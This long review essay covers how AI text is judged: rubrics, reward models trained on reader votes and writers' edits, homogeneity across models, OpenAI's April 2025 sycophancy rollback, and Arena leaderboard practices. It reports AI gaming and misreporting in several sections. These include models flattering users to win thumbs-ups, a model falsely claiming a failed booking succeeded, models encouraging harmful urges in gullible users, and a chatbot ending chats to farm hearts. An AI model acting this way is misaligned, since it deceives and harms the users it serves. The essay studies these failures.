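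Clearer wording is only a partial remedy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of rubrics that a panel of five AI judges disagreed about. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to essay rubrics mostly brought GPT's scores closer to human ones. Examples show a judge what people count as meeting a criterion, which a model rewriting a rubric without human labels cannot find out.

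Who writes a rubric can matter more than who applies it. *RubricBench* (2026) asked people and Gemini to choose the better of two responses, using rubrics written by either humans or Gemini.

| Judge | Accuracy with human-written rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini's rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| people | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing who wrote the rubric lowered performance by about 30 percentage points, compared with 7 to 9 for changing the judge. In one example, Gemini wrote a rubric that ranked following the user's instructions above safety, so the judge accepted a response that broke the rules. The comparison may favour the human rubrics, because people also decided which responses were correct.

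*RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents, found much closer agreement. On 200 tasks, rubrics written by three models produced scores broadly similar to those from a version that people had revised, though the revised version was generally stricter. GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from the revised version by about as much as its own repeated attempts differed from each other. But people who revise a draft tend to keep most of it, so this is weak evidence of what they would have written from scratch. For illustration or fiction, a fairer test would give the same brief to several art directors or editors, have each write a rubric alone, and compare how the rubrics rank the same set of works.

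## Fiction, readers' votes and expert judgement

Writing a rubric for fiction requires putting into words what makes a story good. Two projects avoided this by training reward models on judgements people had already made. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit readers' votes for short stories, and *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used professional writers' edits of AI-written paragraphs.

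### Votes from Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one user posts an idea, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. Nobody compares two stories directly, so Fein and colleagues built comparisons from the vote counts:

1. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens.

2. They paired stories written for the same prompt and dropped pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%.

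3. They kept a pair only if the story with more votes had appeared later. An earlier story has had longer to collect votes, so time alone can't explain why a later one overtook it.

4. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. Step 4 treats a preference for long stories as a bias, although some readers may want longer stories. The step is useful in practice because a small model trained without it mostly picked the longer story, and a generator optimised against such a model could score higher by padding its stories.

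The best reward model picked the story with more votes 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model that Fein and colleagues tried as a judge, scored 73%, and three small open models scored 58% to 66%. Training a reward model to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see what readers had liked. Winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour, as in one about a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, but they didn't typically contain grammatical mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people also upvote for social reasons.

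In a further test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers from the United States and Britain compared the two, they chose the one the reward model had picked as best 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

That result is modest, given that the best and worst of 64 are the two stories with the largest gap in the model's scores. AI stories for the same prompt may differ less than Reddit users' stories do, or the model may have learned features that matter on Reddit but not in this comparison. The 57% figure is more relevant to training a generator, because the model would have to rank the generator's own stories.

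*EnGRICH* (2026) includes LitBench pairs in the training data for a general-purpose reward model, so Reddit readers' taste now has some influence on a judge that isn't limited to fiction.

### Edits by professional writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues object to choosing between two AI drafts because both may be bad. An editor can replace what is wrong in a draft, so the preferred text can be better than anything the generator wrote.

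Chakrabarty and colleagues' training data, called LAMP, consists of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each with a version that a trained writer had edited. The writers made about eight edits per paragraph. Common problems in such drafts include clichés, flowery language, needless explanation and a lack of subtext. Each paragraph also has a score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers trained a fairly small language model on 1,000 of these pairs to predict both the scores and which version was better.

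They tested it on five collections of paired texts. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the text that people had preferred. Pangram is a program for detecting AI-written text, and o3 is a reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Collection | Texts compared | Whose judgement | Edit-trained model | Pangram | GPT-4o | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic Mirror | human and AI | experts | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 67.7 |
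| Art or Artifice | human and AI, or both AI | experts | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 | 85.4 |
| LAMP test set | AI drafts and edited versions | experts | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Style Mimic | both human | experts | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| LM Arena | both AI | the public | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 | 59.6 |

The edit-trained model averages 74%, the highest of any system tested, but its average falls to 68% without the first row. An AI detector scores 100% on that row, so the human text must always have been the right answer, and a model can succeed by recognising AI writing without judging its quality. Style Mimic is a better test of whether a model can judge quality because people wrote both texts. The edit-trained model did about as well as o3 on it.

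GPT-4o's 7.5% means it preferred the AI text in more than nine out of ten pairs. In another example, a language model preferred its own version of a restaurant scene to the original by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the reward model's choices on new text. For each of 100 AI drafts, a language model trained on the writers' edits made 20 revisions, and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers, recruited through master's programmes in creative writing, then ranked that pick, a random revision and the original draft. With 1 as the best rank, the reward model's pick averaged 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the original draft 2.26.

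Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time. They preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when the gap was more than three points. These writers had much the same training as the people who edited the paragraphs, so the result mainly shows agreement within one literary community.

In a later experiment, the researchers set some of the scores themselves. They added to the training data 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each scored 7.5. The retrained model gave 50 excerpts by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while the medians for AI texts written from short prompts ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. Most of the 50 authors were new to the model, so it had learned something general, but its training also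 included the researchers' judgement that prize-winning prose deserves full marks.

### Do experts and ordinary readers want the same thing?

LM Arena is the only one of the five collections with votes from the general public, and the only one where the model trained on writers' edits did no better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the votes may be noisy, which is probably part of the explanation but can't be all of it. With 1,959 pairs, chance rarely moves a score by more than about two points, so o3's 59.6% shows that the votes follow some pattern, which the edit-trained model missed almost entirely.

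One explanation is that the public likes things that professional writers cut. Another is that the texts differ in length. LM Arena's run to as many as 2,500 words, while the model had trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words.

Experts may also agree with one another without agreeing with the public. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert writers largely agreed on how to rank poetry and prose. They treat this as a sign that tastes in creative work converge, but it is weak evidence about the tastes of people who aren't expert writers.

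Neither project had professional writers and ordinary readers judge the same passages. To compare the two groups directly, researchers could ask crowd workers like those in Fein and colleagues' study to rank the drafts and revisions that the nine writers ranked. If the crowd workers ranked the original drafts highest, the writers' edits would be removing things that ordinary readers enjoy.

### Showy, repetitive AI fiction

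The blogger Nostalgebraist analysed stories by DeepSeek's R1 model in a post called "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", which Scott Alexander discusses on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Nostalgebraist complains that R1 crams its stories with "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg for flashy phrases that impress a reader at once. In one example of the style, a jar of someone's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards.

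An experimental OpenAI model trained to write fiction had similar habits. Another writer, Coagulopath, lists recurring features of such stories, including stock images (shadows, echoes, whispers), pairings of the abstract with the concrete, and constant "not this, but that" constructions. Asking for another story mostly produces the same features.

Alexander suggests that the models learned a few easy tricks that impress untrained readers because they had limited capacity, were under strong pressure to do well, and were scored by raters with little training. He compares them to Kenyan pupils, who learn to fill their English exam essays with proverbs and impressive vocabulary because examiners reward both.

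This is a hypothesis, since Alexander says only that both models were "likely" trained on human ratings and offers no evidence about who the raters were. LitBench gives it partial support at best. Reddit's readers rewarded quick effects, but these were jokes and twists rather than ornate similes. The professional writers' edits suggest that experts dislike flowery prose, but not that other readers like it.

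AI judges could also have produced the style. In Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o strongly preferred AI text, so a generator trained on such a judge's scores could become showier even if no human rater wanted that.

The repetition can arise even when raters are careful. Suppose careful readers, given two otherwise equal stories, prefer the one that opens with a striking simile 55% of the time. A generator that initially uses such openings in half its stories, and is trained on those preferences with a penalty weight β of 0.1, ends up using them in 88%. Each reader may have made a sensible choice between two stories, but somebody who reads ten of the trained model's stories will find that about nine open this way.

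### How alike are different models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat one another as well as themselves. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real chats and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. They converted the answers to embeddings and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

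Answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers by two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

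Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities need a better comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. They therefore compared answers that express different ideas to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

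Some of the effect remains in this test. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs. They describe their unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of 2,150 answers from the original study and 80% of 750 answers from newer models. A weaver appeared in only 3% and 14%, respectively, so the answers have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two main groups.

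People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Neither study compares the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Even if models are less varied than people, reward training may not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it is, and they list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination with AI text as possible causes. A better test would be to give each model the same requests before and after preference training. If the river's share was already 80% before that training, raters would not be responsible for it.

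Rewording the prompt can also change the result. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective ones, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled, and the small rise in the effective number of ideas could be due to chance. The researchers didn't measure quality, and asking for startling imagery may well produce more of the phrases Nostalgebraist complains about.

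### Reward scores for contested answers

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs. The 2,296 raters spoke English as their first language, and most came from the United States, Britain or Canada. To earn the top rating, an answer had to provide "highly relevant, accurate, and comprehensive information", a standard that seems poorly suited to metaphors and jokes.

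The researchers were right to worry about answers that people like equally but a reward model scores differently. If the reward model gives one such answer half a point more than another, training with β at 0.1 makes it about 150 times as common as the other, assuming they started out equally common.

Researchers checked how closely various scores tracked the average human rating. The first row of the table uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the wording is according to a language model, reversed so that predictable text scores high. The ranges cover six ways of measuring disagreement among raters.

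| Score | All 750 answers | 120 most contested | 60 most contested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| familiar wording | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.29 | about 0 to 0.18 |
| reward models | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.36 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| AI judges | 0.31 | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.33 |

These are averages, and the six reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46. Jiang and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of score match people substantially less well when raters disagree. For reward models, this depends heavily on how many answers count as contested. Among the 120 most contested answers, the correlation was close to its overall level on most measures of disagreement. Among the 60 most contested, it was lower than overall on all six measures, though on one of them by less than 0.01. With only 60 answers, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.13.

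They also found lower correlations among answers of similar average quality. This result is hard to interpret, because any score will correlate less with human ratings when those ratings are closer together. If a score has a correlation of 0.33 with human ratings, and the researchers keep only answers whose ratings vary half as much, the correlation should fall to about 0.17 even if the score works just as well. The same problem affects contested answers. Their average ratings tend to be close together, because individual ratings that range from 1 to 5 usually average out near the middle.

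### A bias towards familiar text

The 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the loss of variety partly to raters' preferences. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, people systematically prefer familiar, typical text to novel alternatives, which the paper calls typicality bias. The problem is therefore in the preference data as well as in the training method.

Suppose the reward reflects both quality and familiarity, with familiarity measured by the probability that the base model, the model before any preference training, gives to the text:

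reward = quality + α × log(base probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias. KL-penalised training adds reward/β, plus a constant, to the log-probability of each text. If it starts from the base model, the result is

log(new probability) = (1 + α/β) × log(base probability) + quality/β + a constant

For texts of equal quality, the new probability is therefore proportional to the base probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. Any power above 1 makes common texts more common and rare ones rarer. In the table, a base model compares time to a river in 50% of cases, to a weaver in 30% and to a thief in 20%, and all three metaphors are equally good.

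| α | β | Power | River | Weaver | Thief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 11 | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

Raters would hardly notice a bias of this size in themselves, because with α at 0.1 they would choose the river over the thief only 52% of the time. Yet with β at 0.01, within the range Slocum and colleagues consider typical, the finished model would produce the river almost every time. If several companies' base models favour the river, the same bias would also make their finished models more alike.

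The effect is much weaker if raters respond to a text's average familiarity per word rather than its total familiarity. For a story of 500 tokens, the familiarity bonus is α/500 times the log-probability. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the power drops from 6 to 1.01, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. The theory is therefore more plausible for short answers, or for a choice between a few basic ideas, than for the exact wording of a long story.

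The ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected for another purpose provide some evidence of the bias. Familiar wording predicted the average rating slightly better than the reward models did on average. But the familiar answers may also have been better, since clumsy or confused answers are both unlikely and bad. Perplexity, the measure of familiarity, is also an average per token, so this result supports only the weaker version of the theory. Isolating the bias would require pairs of equally good texts to which the base model assigns different probabilities.

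*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This could help if a model can describe a range of answers but doesn't produce that range when asked repeatedly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model given a target of 70% fives and 30% fours answered five in all 200 attempts.

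*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the *Verbalized Sampling* remedy against a plain request to list all the answers, using simple questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers, the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt covered 77.6% of the possibilities with GPT-4o and 89.3% with a small Llama model, compared with 92.8% and 92.4% for the plain request. Adding only the request for probabilities to the plain request raised coverage slightly with Llama, to 93.8%, but lowered it with GPT-4o, to 87.2%. Asking for many answers at once may therefore provide most of the benefit, with or without the probabilities.

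## User votes in ChatGPT's April 2025 update and on Arena

Researchers collected votes that Reddit users had already cast on stories, but chatbot companies ask their users to vote. OpenAI used votes from ChatGPT users to train an April 2025 update and to decide whether to release it. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. AI companies also test their models on Arena, where visitors vote between two answers. Also in April 2025, Meta's use of Arena started a dispute about what the site's ranking measures.

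### A new reward signal

ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The April update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

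OpenAI is more certain of some parts of its explanation than of others.

| Claim | How OpenAI puts it |
| --- | --- |
| the update added a reward signal from thumbs data | stated as fact |
| the changes caused the flattery in combination, though each had looked good alone | "may have", in an "early assessment" |
| together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had held flattery in check | "we believe" |
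| users' votes amplified the shift | "likely" |
| memory makes flattery worse | seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI's shorter post from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more bluntly that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither post reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

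OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave each reward signal, but a hypothetical example shows how adding a signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. If votes have 10% of the total weight, the candid reply leads by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.13. If they have 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.08. A model that is equally likely to give either reply before training, and trains with a penalty weight β of 0.1, ends up giving the flattering reply 21% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second.

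### The decision to release

OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The company's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, its term for flattery and excessive agreement, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked this behaviour.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users a new version and compares the results. The company tracks users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side replies they choose, and how much they use ChatGPT. Drawing on a New York Times investigation that interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one candidate, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

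Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. According to the company, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the channel wasn't part of the formal testing, but they give different impressions of how much OpenAI knew.

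OpenAI writes that "we" chose to launch the update because the users who tried the model had responded well, without naming anyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but they don't say who made the final decision either.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

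### Why the live trial missed the problem

The A/B test correctly found that users liked HH. But the update had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test counted the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery, training produces more of it, and the result scores as an improvement in the test. The test used new votes, but they came from the same kind of user, also just after reading a reply. Image researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a generator with the same score they used to train it.

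The A/B test's other measures were not much more independent, because a flattering chatbot can also win side-by-side comparisons and bring people back the next day. Frequent use isn't a reliable sign of benefit either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may cause harm, or unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, and OpenAI can't determine which is true from a rise in use.

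The expert testers instead judged whether the model's behaviour fitted the Model Spec, which they knew well, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the users' approval. The complaints after release were also new evidence, though they came from the most vocal users and don't show what the average user thought. When OpenAI made a less validating model the default in August, other users complained that it was cold.

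OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try updates early and announce even small changes. In the shorter post, OpenAI said it would offer a choice of personalities and weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

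None of this takes users' votes out of training, and the commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### Experiments with user feedback

Some months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model was supposed to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model lower for admitting it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

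In another setting, users asked for advice about urges such as using drugs or stealing. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent enough to reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An A/B test that averages over all users would hardly detect the change, and might show it as an improvement. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

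Other language models simulated the users, including the clues that someone was gullible, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens in real chats. But it shows that a training method can find a small exploitable group if one exists.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a test with real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users give to about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier chat models that hadn't been trained for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. They then trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in the weight given to this score. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three.

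| Weight on Love score | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a chat, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight learned to end conversations early, and in some cases it said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on the score also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

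The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The reward model's predictions about hearts therefore held up even when it was used as a training target, but the extra hearts came with less helpful answers. The paper's introduction says the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the 16% drop contradicts this. The 9.7% gain is also less certain than it looks, because the significance test treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many. Even then, the result was only just significant (p = 0.034).

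*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on the repeated retraining of chat models in public use, reports similar problems with scores that predict thumbs-ups. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the score favours long answers over questions. They also tend to vote at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative votes, so a reward model can predict votes well from the type of use rather than the quality of the reply. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using such scores as a direct training target and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

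*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. Developers can then count some behaviours in a reply's favour and others against it. This makes a trick like the repeated goodbyes easier to spot and penalise, but they have to decide which behaviours are good signs.

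### How Arena calculates ratings

Visitors to Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, giving one score to each AI model instead of one to each answer. A gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula equals about 174 points on the Elo scale, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes and a 17-point lead means 52%.

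Arena can compare two models without pairing them directly. If A beats B twice for every loss, and B does the same against C, Arena's formula implies that A would beat C four times for every loss. This works only if the votes concern similar tasks. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena retired earlier keeps a score based on the older mix. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues showed that retiring one just before the tasks changed could also reorder the rest of the ranking.

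### The best of several equal models

Singh and colleagues mainly object to private testing. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under false names and see the results, but lists only publicly available models. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025.

If a company tests several equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,200, some will score above 1,200 by luck and others below, because the number of votes is limited. If each variant faces opponents of known, equal strength and there are no ties, the standard error of its rating is about 347/√votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. A company that publishes only the highest score will, on average, overstate its model's rating by the number of points in the table.

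| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Votes cast after release reduce the excess. If the best of 27 variants starts with 3,000 votes and receives 3,000 more, its excess falls from 13 points to about 6 if Arena pools the two sets, and to zero if Arena counts only the new votes.

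Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena responded publicly that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only its best score is exploiting that noise.

Arena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replies that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

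A company could gain 100 points by picking the best of ten variants only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the noise in 1,000 votes. Most of that gain would have to come from real differences in how much Arena's visitors like each variant, so new votes wouldn't remove it. Arena considers this testing a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, but the model it finds is the one Arena's visitors like best.

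### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score of 1,417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The blogger Willison later noticed in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

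Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this Llama 4 model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes and promised to update its rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that Arena hadn't specifically forbidden customised models and that the model's label included the word "Experimental".

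A fall from second to 32nd is too large to result from luck in choosing among equal variants. The two versions behaved differently, and visitors preferred the chattier one. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they can't say how Meta picked the experimental version or how much its 27 tests helped.

### Training on Arena's data

Companies can also learn from the prompts and votes their models receive on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Some prompts recur, so data from one month helps companies' models win votes the next. Of the prompts in a December 2024 sample, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

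To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, their win rates against a Llama model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement was specific to Arena's kind of prompt. Arena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decided the Arena-Hard results. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about visitors' votes than about Arena-Hard, though Arena-Hard rankings have closely matched rankings based on those votes in the past.

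Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Arena denies favouring large companies. It says any developer can test as many variants as Arena's system can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score, limit each company to about three variants at a time, and list the models it retires. By their count, Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models but had officially retired only 47.

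In rules dated September 8, 2025, LMArena, as the site was then called, says it keeps a public list of retired models. If a company tested a model privately before releasing it, the site marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes correct for most of the luck in the private score. Companies may still test several variants, and only they see the private results, so readers can't tell how many versions a company tried before it found one that visitors liked.

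### What votes capture and what they leave out

Han and colleagues argue for using votes because hired raters follow the researchers' guidelines, and their priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. Kirstain and colleagues argued for letting people judge pictures made from their own prompts because users know what they meant by a request. Users also bring new tasks as their needs change, so researchers don't have to think of them first.

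Voters are still an unusual group. Users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to one message in 1,000, and these hearts are concentrated in areas such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Software developers are overrepresented among Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

Users also vote before they can regret relying on a response. A traveller may give a thumbs-up when a chatbot says a flight is booked, then find out at the airport that there is no ticket. Hired raters judge just as early, but researchers can show them that the booking failed and tell them to mark down the false claim.

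People affected by a reply often can't vote on it. OpenAI found that its April update could fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. If someone furious with a colleague asks whether to send a harsh email and ChatGPT eagerly encourages it, the sender may rate the reply highly, but the colleague who receives the email can't rate the reply. Instructions for raters or a rubric can require the model to consider the colleague, if whoever writes them thinks to include that requirement.

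## Keeping disagreement in the data

Arena and ChatGPT count votes from any user who gives one. Some researchers choose participants more deliberately and record who gave which answer, so that anyone using the data can see where people disagree. They have done this for chat and, on a smaller scale, for pictures.

### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant first described their background, values and wishes for AI, then held about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about the person's values, and two were about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer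 good.

Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, rating this at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of models depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

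Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small groups choose a model for everybody. Each group picked the model it rated highest, and the researchers checked how a wider population had rated that model. In the American data, groups of 100 White people chose models that suited the whole population at least as well as those chosen by representative groups of 100. But their choices suited non-White people less well, which the overall average hid.

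Even the most popular model in the American sample was participants' first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that one model can't satisfy everyone. They are probably right, but some of the other 55% of choices may reflect near-ties rather than lasting differences in taste.

The participants all spoke English, and a larger share of them were White, Western and educated than in the world population. But the project was cheap. Participants' pay came to about £15,750 in total, at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes each.

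### Answers that nobody offers

Recruiting varied people doesn't help if they all choose between similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, the data can't show this difference.

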